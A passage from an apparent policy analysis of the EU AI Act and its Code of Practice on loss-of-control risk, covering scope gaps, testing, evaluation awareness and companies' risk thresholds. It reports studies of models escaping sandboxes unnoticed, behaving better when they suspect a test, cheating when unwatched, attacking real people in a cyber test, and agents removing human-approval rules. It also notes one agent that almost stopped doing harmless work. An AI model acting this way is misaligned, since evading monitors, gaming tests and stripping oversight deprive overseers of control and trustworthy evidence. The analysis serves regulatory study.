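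The Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's life, and expects the provider to assess the model's risks from then on. The Code follows the same approach. A signatory may schedule its lighter tests by the amount of training computation or the stage of development, so some can fall well before release. It must also confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which may be early in training. But the Code is only a way of meeting the Act's duties, so it cannot extend them. If Article 2(8) excludes some activity from the Act, a company that breaks a Code commitment about that activity has probably not broken the law.

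The provisions fit together best if the duties also cover the period before a model goes on sale. On this reading, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must deal with the model's risks from the main training run onwards, and Article 2(8) protects only research that never leads to a product on the EU market. This gives Article 55(1)(b) a practical effect, but it leaves a gap, because a company that later decides not to sell the model might turn out never to have had any duties. It is also unclear whether the AI Office could act against a company in the middle of training, when a warning would be most useful.

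Lawyers are still working on these points. In April 2026 the Institute for Law & AI and a Cambridge research centre launched the first scholarly commentary devoted to this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, writes in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace part of the difficulty to the Act's design, because its drafters tacitly assumed that a model has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. These assumptions suit a finished product better than a model that can act on its own while people are still building it.

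### A shelved model, an in-house model and a model under test

If a company trains a model well above the threshold, then permanently shelves it because of what it finds in testing, the EU duties almost certainly do not apply. The company is not the model's provider because it never placed the model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes the testing. It may not even have had to notify the European Commission, because the Commission's *General FAQ* describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market".

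This gap matters even when a company shelves a dangerous model, as a careful company should. The model could have escaped during the tests that alarmed the company. It also still exists as a file that someone could steal, and the Act's cybersecurity duty would not apply to it.

A harder case is a model that the company never sells but uses internally, perhaps to write software or design the next model. This is often called internal deployment, and it may be where loss of control is most likely to start. A company may well keep its strongest model for itself, at least for a time, and may give it access to the code and computers it would need to copy or improve itself. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the Cambridge Commentary, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

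The wording of Article 2(1) makes it harder to argue that the Act covers this use. The article covers companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing on the market.

Pistillo's best reply relies on recital 97, which treats a company's model as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful at work, and adding these makes it part of a system, so most serious internal use would fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover in-house use of weak, specialised AI but not of the strongest models.

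The argument is good but open to challenge. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo uses this rule to reject a different recital that would widen the exception for research. A company's lawyers could use it in the same way against recital 97. That recital also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission took this exception to apply only to models without systemic risk, which would bring every advanced in-house model under the rules. The July 2025 guidelines are more cautious. They count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU, without specifically mentioning systemic risk at that point.

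Using a model internally to build the next one looks essential under this test if the next model goes on sale and the company could not have built it without the first. If the first model only saved the company's engineers some time, that use probably isn't essential.

A company might also claim the scientific exception in Article 2(6), which covers models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow, since the Act treats product-oriented research differently. Pistillo bases the distinction on EU chemicals law, where scientific research means using small quantities under controlled conditions, and scaling up production counts as product development. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be science, while a model that improves the company's training methods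 would not. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is limited, because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on a very large scale.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers American companies' internal use of their models, because "putting into service" means use in the EU and these companies do most of their work in the US. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in Europe use the in-house system, or use research that it produced elsewhere. Whether EU law covers the riskiest use of a model in California might therefore depend on whether staff in Europe can access the model. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

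The rules most clearly cover internal tests of a model that is already on the EU market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the model reaches the market, and the duties then apply to everything the provider does with it. The Commission also treats later versions developed by the provider from the same main training run as the same model, so a company cannot avoid the rules by calling such a version a prototype.

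If the company starts a new main training run, however, the result is a new model, and the doubts about unreleased models apply to it. Tests of the existing model and the new one on the same day could then have a different legal status, even though the new model is probably more capable and more dangerous.

### Military models and open models

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the exclusion refers to systems and not to general-purpose models, a company that sells a model to the public keeps its duties even if it also sells the model to an army. A model that a contractor trained solely for a defence ministry would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because it would not reach the ordinary market and the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

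The EU had little choice about this, because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The gap still matters to an assessor, because international law does not release a state from its duty to prevent harm when its own army is the source, and a state has more control over its army than over any company. A full assessment of Europe would also have to cover the defence rules of 27 countries. Most other states cannot justify the same gap this way, because their national governments have power over both companies and the military.

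The Act covers openly released models, which anyone can download, run and change. It spares providers of open models some paperwork, but if a model has systemic risk, its provider has the same duties as if the model were closed. Putting a model on a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market.

The rules are less satisfactory once an open model has been downloaded. According to Recital 112, compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release. Nobody can recall the copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies the model becomes its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who did it would normally have no duties under Article 55.

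The original provider therefore has to consider such changes before release. The Commission excuses it from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This puts the duty on the right party, but it also means that the assessment before release is the last real chance to prevent harm.

### Market access and territory

The gaps for shelved and in-house models both arise because the Act's duties depend on access to the EU market, while a state's duty of prevention depends on territory and control. The two overlap when a company builds and sells its model in the same place, but in other cases one can apply without the other.

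| Situation | Do the Act's systemic-risk duties apply? | Does an EU state's duty of prevention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model in California and sells it in the EU | Yes | Hardly; the duty falls mainly on the United States |
| A company trains a model in Paris and shelves it | No | Yes |
| A company trains a model in Paris and sells it only outside the EU | No | Yes |
| A foreign company runs an in-house model in a Finnish data centre | Unclear | Yes |
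| A member state's defence ministry trains its own model | No | Yes |

In the California case, the EU does more than its territorial duty requires. Gardhouse and colleagues say the rules' reach beyond EU territory has practical relevance for firms worldwide. This reach has probably done more for safety than a purely territorial rule could, because the leading American developers want European customers.

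In the other cases the EU does, or may do, less than its duty requires. The gap is small in practice for a European developer that sells only abroad, since a developer is unlikely to ignore its home market. The gap is larger for data centres. A foreign company could use computers in the EU for training or internal work without offering its product there, and if a model escaped from those computers, the escape would begin in the EU.

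Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can also avoid a provider's duties by clearly ruling out the use of its model in the EU. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that firm takes on the duties. It would have to assess a model it did not train, perhaps without access to the training records or earlier tests. The original developer could carry on as before. Its withdrawal from the EU would protect Europeans from the product, but a model that spread itself across the internet could still reach them.

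A country with AI developers on its own territory can regulate them without a market rule. It can attach duties to the training run itself, wherever the company plans to sell the model. An assessor should therefore check whether the rules in the United States or China cover advanced models that companies develop and use at home, including those they never release, rather than whether those rules match the EU's.

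### The EU's grade on coverage

The EU's rating here is *partly met*. Its rules clearly cover advanced models on the EU market, including open models and those from foreign companies, and they still apply during later internal tests. The threshold is becoming outdated, but the Commission can make up for that if it uses its power to designate models.

*Met* would require that developers have no lawful way to avoid the rules, but a developer can avoid them by keeping its model off the market. It almost certainly has no duties for a model that it shelves, and it has at least a respectable argument that it has none for a model that it uses in-house. Competent lawyers could disagree about the in-house model, so this part of the standard is also hard to apply consistently. The Commission could reduce the doubt by stating in its guidelines that internal use of a model with systemic risk always counts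 as placing it on the market, though a court might not agree. Removing the doubt would require amending Article 2 so that the duties start with the main training run.

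## Checking how loss of control is identified and tested for

A company that follows the Code has to look for the risk of loss of control in every model in scope, test for it, and normally let outsiders test for it too. The procedure is detailed and mostly sensible, but the science of testing is its weak point. The leading models now often suspect they are being tested, and it is hard to tell how much this changes their behaviour.

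### Identifying the risk

Under Commitment 2, a company lists possible risks, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. But it must always treat loss of control as systemic, so it cannot skip the later steps by arguing that its model behaves well.

Next, the company writes scenarios in which people might lose control. Measure 2.2, a single sentence in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, calls only for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. A company could therefore describe a model that copies itself to a rented server and leave out one that quietly weakens the software monitoring it. The omission would carry through to the company's risk analysis, which is built on these scenarios.

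A signatory must consider what it knows about serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. Two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, so a signatory would struggle to justify having no scenario in which a model does the same.

### Self-replication, self-improvement and deception

The Code treats self-replication, self-improvement and deception as sources of risk, but it bans none of them. A company may release a model that can copy itself if it has assessed the danger and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The Code also separates what a model can do (its capabilities, such as replicating itself or evading oversight) from what it tends to do (its propensities, such as seeking power). This matters because a model that can copy itself but never tries to is much less worrying than one that tries whenever it can.

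There are decent reasons not to have a ban. Copying a model to another server takes the skills of an ordinary systems administrator, and companies sell models partly for those skills. Self-improvement is even harder to outlaw, since AI companies already use their models to write code and do research for the next generation. A company could get around a ban on unauthorised improvement by authorising everything. The Code avoids this problem by treating self-improvement as a source of risk whether or not the company has approved it. The drawback of having no ban is that no behaviour automatically stops a release unless the company's own risk tiers require it.

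The Code's definition of loss of control is much easier to meet than the best-known scientific one. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by many governments, uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) compares the report's definition with the Code's and notes that the report's 2025 edition also requires "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control may be expensive or even impossible, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) quotes the wording as "extremely costly or impossible". According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the 2026 edition links such scenarios to abilities like evading oversight and carrying out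 long-term plans.

The two definitions give different answers in some fairly ordinary cases.

| Case | Loss of control under the Code? | Under the 2026 Safety Report? |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to an outside server, and the company deletes the copy the next day | Yes, for a day | Probably not, since regaining control was cheap |
| Copies of a model spread to thousands of computers and nobody can remove them | Yes | Yes |
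| A model changes its own training code without permission, and engineers undo the change | Arguably, since they could not reliably direct it | No |
| A model hides its abilities from testers but still obeys a shutdown command | Arguably, for the same reason | No |
| A company tells a model to improve its successor and can stop it at any time | No, but the company must assess the risk | No |

The Code's definition is better for a duty of prevention because it covers cases in which a model deceives its overseers or tampers with its own training, when a regulator still has time to act. A regulator that relied on the Safety Report's definition would be waiting for something close to a catastrophe.

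But because no model is perfectly reliable, almost any act of disobedience could count as loss of control under the Code's definition. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that neither the Code nor California's SB 53 defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For models that companies use in-house, they propose that control is lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could measure this by comparing how long its staff need to notice and stop a model with how long the model would need to do damage.

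### What the tests must be like

Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company first gathers information that is not specific to the model, from sources such as research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It then runs tests, which the Code calls model evaluations. These must be "at least state-of-the-art", and some must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

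Appendix 3 requires these tests to have internal validity, which means that the results are accurate for the test setting, and external validity, which means that they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the results.

Testers have to bring out the full range of what the model can do. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on tests). They also have to test the model with the kind of tools and supporting software it will have when it is in use. The company must give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs).

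For most risks and methods, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for designing, running and analysing the tests. This is only an example, so a company that took ten days would not automatically be in breach. The figure is still useful to an assessor, who could ask a company that tested for only a week why that was enough.

These standards apply only to the full assessment before release, not to the lighter tests during development. A model that a company is still training or already using in-house may therefore have had only a few automated checks.

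### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

The Code also requires tests by independent external evaluators. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and they must have expertise in the risk and handle information securely. The company must give them adequate access, time and resources.

A company does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from trivial differences, on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. The company must also foresee no materially different scenario for the new model and know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's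 procedure.

This exception should not help a company that is releasing its strongest model yet. But it is less safe for loss of control than for other risks, because a model that sandbags would get low scores. The condition about known differences has a similar weakness, since a company that hasn't looked closely at its model's tendencies won't know that they have changed.

The other exception is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations have the skills to test for loss of control. If they are all busy, a company can release its most capable model without any outside test and still comply with the Code. A government can make this less likely by funding its own evaluators,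 roughly as the United Kingdom has done with its AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Estimating probability and severity

After testing, the company works out how the model could cause harm and estimates the probability and severity. The Code allows the estimate to be a percentage range or a single word such as "moderate". Carlucci and colleagues explain why a precise number would be hard to defend, although allowing a single word looks lax.

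The usual method is to split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. For a model that escapes, a simple version would be:

P(disaster) = P(it tries) × P(it gets out, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, if it gets out) × P(serious harm, if nobody stops it)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company puts the first probability, that the model would try, at 1% and the other three at 10% each. The result is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. If the model would actually try 20% of the time, the result is one in 5,000, so the estimate is only as good as the company's knowledge of what the model tends to do.

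This method works better for cyber-attacks, because analysts have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data. Carlucci and colleagues find that every stage of the method fails for loss of control. There is no agreed way to divide up the scenarios, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to provide the numbers the method needs.

A rough label may then be less misleading than a precise number. But one company's "moderate" may be another's "low", so an assessor can't compare them. The Code could have companies show which assumption changes their estimate most, which would be more informative than a number or a label.

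### Watching the model after release

Signatories must also monitor a model once it is on the market. They can, for example, collect reports from users, pay people to find faults, and look at the model's hidden reasoning. They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

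Monitoring matters a great deal for loss of control because it shows what the model does in real work, but it is getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of using one advanced AI to watch another's actions and written reasoning, and warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

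The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes, so a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may now miss much more of its thinking.

The researchers also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off,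 and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions. The trend is still a bad sign for rules that rely on monitoring to catch what tests miss.

### Models that suspect a test

In another of UK AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not mean that it was sure or that it behaved differently. A model that considered this just as often during ordinary work would be unable to tell tests from ordinary work. For the Code's purposes, the suspicion matters if it changes what the model does.

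The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can skew the results comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it took covert actions. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when it believed it was being tested, so an ordinary test would have understated the danger.

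The effect may be larger in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose a very obvious trap, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

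Anthropic's own figures also support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of the most important part, which is whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much. A regulator would need that estimate to judge how far to trust the audit.

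Models often recognise a test without writing that down, so reading their reasoning does not solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

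Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. An assessor should be wary of any company that dismisses a bad result because the model suspected a simulation but accepts good results from models that were just as suspicious.

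The Code already addresses some of this by requiring companies to minimise deception during tests, but it does not specify how to do so or how much remaining deception would make a test worthless.

### A test that most models failed

Some dangers show up clearly even in a simple test. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) used 157 simulated office conversations to test AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act in several steps. Thirty conversations dealt with risks listed in the Code. The agent could list, read and write files in a closed folder, and nothing indicated that it was in a test.

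In one of the loss-of-control scenarios, the user asks the agent to explain a company's rules for releasing new models and to make a harmless edit. The user then mentions that a vice-president wants the next release out by Friday, and finally asks the agent to change or remove the requirement for human approval. The researchers judged the agent by what was in the file afterwards, regardless of what it had said in the conversation, and counted unclear cases as safe.

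Across nine models, agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of all risky cases and in an average of 93.3% of the loss-of-control scenarios. Six of the nine models failed every loss-of-control scenario, and the best, Kimi K2.6, failed 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall failure rate, at 20.5%, but failed 80% of the loss-of-control scenarios. A model can therefore have a good overall safety score and still do very badly on loss of control, which supports the Code's requirement to analyse each risk separately.

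The result is less alarming than it sounds. Each model probably faced only about ten loss-of-control scenarios, and several of the models were small and cheap. More importantly, the agents did what a human asked, whereas under the Code, people lose control when they can no longer direct a model. The benchmark shows that models will readily help a hurried person remove a safeguard, which could weaken control over later models. It provides little evidence about whether a model would resist its operators or escape from them.

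Bisconti and colleagues also ran some of the models inside other software. In OpenAI's Codex program, the overall failure rate of GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, largely because the agent did very little. It almost stopped making even harmless edits. The Code is right to make companies test a model in the setting where people will use it, and an assessor should also check how well the model did its ordinary work during the same tests.

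### Failures outside the model

People can also lose control when the model does nothing unusual. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a disaster if the controls around it are poor. They start from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, which actions they can take, and what information comes back to them, then asks how each action could lead to harm, perhaps because it comes too late or is based on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

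Carlucci and colleagues applied this method and two related ones to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based the company on published safety policies, laws and research, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents named someone who could expand the AI's use, but nobody who could pause the AI or restrict its use. The researchers also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent that works much faster.

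The researchers acknowledge that real companies may have filled these gaps without telling anyone. They also acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw up a different list of hazards, so the method would not guarantee that two assessors agree. But it is useful for finding problems that no test of the model would reveal, such as nobody having the authority to stop an agent that behaved well in testing.

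The Code allows for analysis of the people and procedures that are supposed to control a model. It lists the level of human oversight as a source of risk and tells signatories to consider the wider system around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. But Appendix 3 is about testing models, and the Code has no comparable appendix on testing those people and procedures.

### "At least state of the art" when the best test is weak

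The Code requires a company's tests to keep up with the forefront of the field, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with a simpler method. A company can therefore meet this part of the Code by properly running the best available test for deception, even if that test is poor.

Other provisions limit how far the company can rely on the result. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for the limits of the tests. It must also update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the tests' external validity or if testing methods improve substantially. A weak test should therefore make the company more cautious, but the company decides how much more.

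Read strictly, the Code's requirement for external validity may be impossible to meet for a model that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. Under the glossary, however, a company may show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Regulators will probably have to accept this, because otherwise nobody could comply. But this leaves a problem that the Code does not resolve, because a company could then meet the standard partly by writing down that its test is unrealistic.

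Supporters of a moving standard can point out that older testing methods have quickly become outdated. Reading a model's chain of thought was a reasonable way to look for hidden aims in mid-2025, but it now misses a lot, and a Code that prescribed it as sufficient would still accept it. Under the actual Code, the standard can rise as soon as somebody finds a better test. Anthropic has already suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in some of its models and found that certain kinds of bad behaviour increased. Other signatories should now have to explain why they don't do something similar.

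Apollo Research wants to go further and give outside evaluators the same access as a company's own testers, including the model's activations and any tools for suppressing test awareness. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from better access, but its argument is sound, because an outsider who can only ask a model questions cannot check whether the model has recognised the test but not said so.

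The objection to a moving standard is that it gives an assessor nothing fixed to apply. No official list says which tests for loss of control count as state of the art. Much of the best work on these tests happens inside the leading companies, so they know more about the standard than their supervisor does. The science is also unsettled, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same tests were good enough.

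This objection is right about the quality of a test but overstated as a criticism of the whole Code. An assessor can check whether the company tested for loss of control at all, whether an independent evaluator took part, and whether the testers had the model version with the fewest safeguards. The company's Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the company must keep a record of why it chose its methods. An assessor could reasonably also ask how the company measured the effect of test awareness on its results.

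The AI Office could settle much of the rest by publishing dated guidance on what counts as state of the art for this risk. Companies would then know what the regulator expected when they released a model, and the standard could still rise afterwards. That would fit due diligence, which can also become more demanding over time. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code recommended ongoing guidance of this kind, along with a review of the Code perhaps every two years.

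### The EU's grade on testing

The EU's grade on testing is *partly met*. The Act requires every provider in scope to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, and the Code makes clear that, for signatories, this includes testing for loss of control. A company that has not signed can still dispute what it must test for, and it is not expressly required to use outside evaluators. Even a signatory can use a model in-house after lighter tests, when the risk may already be acute.

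A state cannot require a reliable test that nobody has invented, so the poor state of the science does not lower the grade. But it makes the EU rules less convincing as a measure, because a country could copy Commitments 2 and 3 word for word and still receive reports of reassuring results from models that detected they were being tested.

To be rated *met*, the EU would have to explicitly require all providers in scope to test for loss of control. It would also have to require the full tests before a new model gets access to the provider's code and computers, rather than when the model goes on sale.

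## Checking who decides that a risk is acceptable and what safeguards follow

Under the Code, once a company has its test results, it decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to go ahead with, using limits that it has also set. It has to explain the decision and the limits to the AI Office, and it may not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable risk of losing control.

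### How a company reaches its decision

Commitment 4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, requires a signatory to write down its limits in advance. For loss of control and the other three risks that the Code specifies, these must include risk tiers. A company may use other criteria only for a risk that it has identified itself, and only if tiers don't suit that risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and they may also cover what it tends to do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write another.

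The Framework also outlines the safeguards that the company would need at each tier, and includes an estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. A regulator could use these estimates to judge which safeguards a company ought to be building now. Forecasting is hard, and signatories are still working out how to do it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Commission's taskforce of signatories considered combining several companies' estimates into one view for the industry.

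The company must leave a safety margin when it compares a model with its tiers. The margin has to allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that missed some of what it can do, and for safeguards that people or the model might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure.

The company may proceed with developing, using or selling the model only if it finds each systemic risk, and all of them together, acceptable. It must also act if an acceptable risk can be expected to become unacceptable soon. Its Model Report must explain how it made the decision and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An assessor should read that list first, because it commits the company to conditions that an outsider can check later.

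### Two companies with the same test result

Suppose two signatories, A and B, run the same test on equally capable models. Each model completes 30% of the test's tasks, which are ones a model would have to manage to copy itself to outside computers. Under its Framework, A must halt at 50%. A safety margin of 10 points lowers that limit to 40%, so A proceeds. B's Framework requires it to halt at 25%. Its model exceeds that limit even before B subtracts a margin, so B stops.

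Both companies can satisfy the text of the Code, because each has a measurable tier, a margin and a rule that it followed. B also needs a higher tier that its model has not reached, but it can meet that requirement by writing one.

B does not have to stop for good. It can add safeguards and reassess the model, or it can revise its Framework to raise the limit to 45%. If it raised the limit, it would have to record and explain the change and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Code requires a Framework to stay state of the art but does not forbid raising a limit. Meanwhile, A is selling its model, which gives B a strong commercial reason to reconsider its limit.

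The AI Office could still challenge A on several points. A has to show how its limit keeps the risk acceptable, and for that it must explain what the percentage means in practice. Suppose a model succeeds at some crucial task in three attempts out of ten. If it can try five times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

At A's practical limit of 40%, the figure is 92%. A would need to show that its staff would notice the failed attempts, or that the real task is much harder than the test.

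The AI Office can also challenge the margin. If the test has 20 tasks, a score of 30% means six successes, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so the model's real success rate could be above the 50% limit. With 200 tasks, the interval is about 24% to 37%, which stays below 40%. The AI Office could therefore reject a 10-point margin for the shorter test and accept it for the longer one without choosing a threshold of its own. Even the longer test doesn't account for a model that deliberately underperformed because it suspected a test, so A should have a further allowance for that.

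The AI Office can also compare A with its competitors, because the Code defines "appropriate" partly by best practice among providers. If most of them halted at around 25%, A would need a very good reason for 50%. The comparison is much less useful if they all raise their limits together. In that case the AI Office could rely on the Code's recitals, in which signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

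Two assessors would probably agree on whether A had followed its own rules, but they could easily disagree on the more important question of whether those rules were good enough.

### What three signatories have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the Code. Their public documents may not be the full Frameworks that the AI Office receives, but they show roughly how precise the companies are willing to be.

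OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes the Framework the company uses for the EU. It has three tiers for loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model reliably completes well-defined tasks and deceives people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. At the middle tier, it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade various kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

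None of these tiers has a numerical threshold, and OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable tiers, although the unpublished version may contain the measurements. The top tier describes a model that monitoring cannot catch, so the company might not find out that its model had reached that tier.

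OpenAI partly deals with this by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It did this for cyber-attacks in the summer of 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that it maintains alongside the new one, requires safeguards during the development of a model at the critical level. So a limit that a company sets for itself can require safeguards even for a model that it has no plans to release.

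But the company can also change the limit. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The new version may well be stricter, but it is still awkward for a regulator if a company redrafts its limits just as its models approach them.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It has "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The level closest to loss of control is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined", according to the definition quoted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI. The reviewer calls this definition notably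 vague, because it is unclear which tests would show whether a model meets it, and thinks this level may be the most important one to get right.

The wording is still an improvement on the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which treated its levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) as illustrations and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Now a model at the tracked level is acceptable if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second option is lenient because tests of tendencies are weak. Google DeepMind also applies this condition only to external release and high-risk internal use, whereas the Code's rule on proceeding also covers further development. Google might reply that a model nobody is using is unlikely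 to do harm, but that is less convincing when the risk comes from the model itself rather than from its users.

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has tiers that cover sabotage and loss of control, to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is separate and voluntary, but has the most specific thresholds of the three companies. A model reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

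Anthropic explains that doubling the pace means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it is 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the pace is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output. A regulator might want an earlier warning, and Anthropic accepts that lower thresholds might be sensible.

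Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models has no numbers. It applies when people rely heavily on a model and give it access to sensitive assets, and when sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

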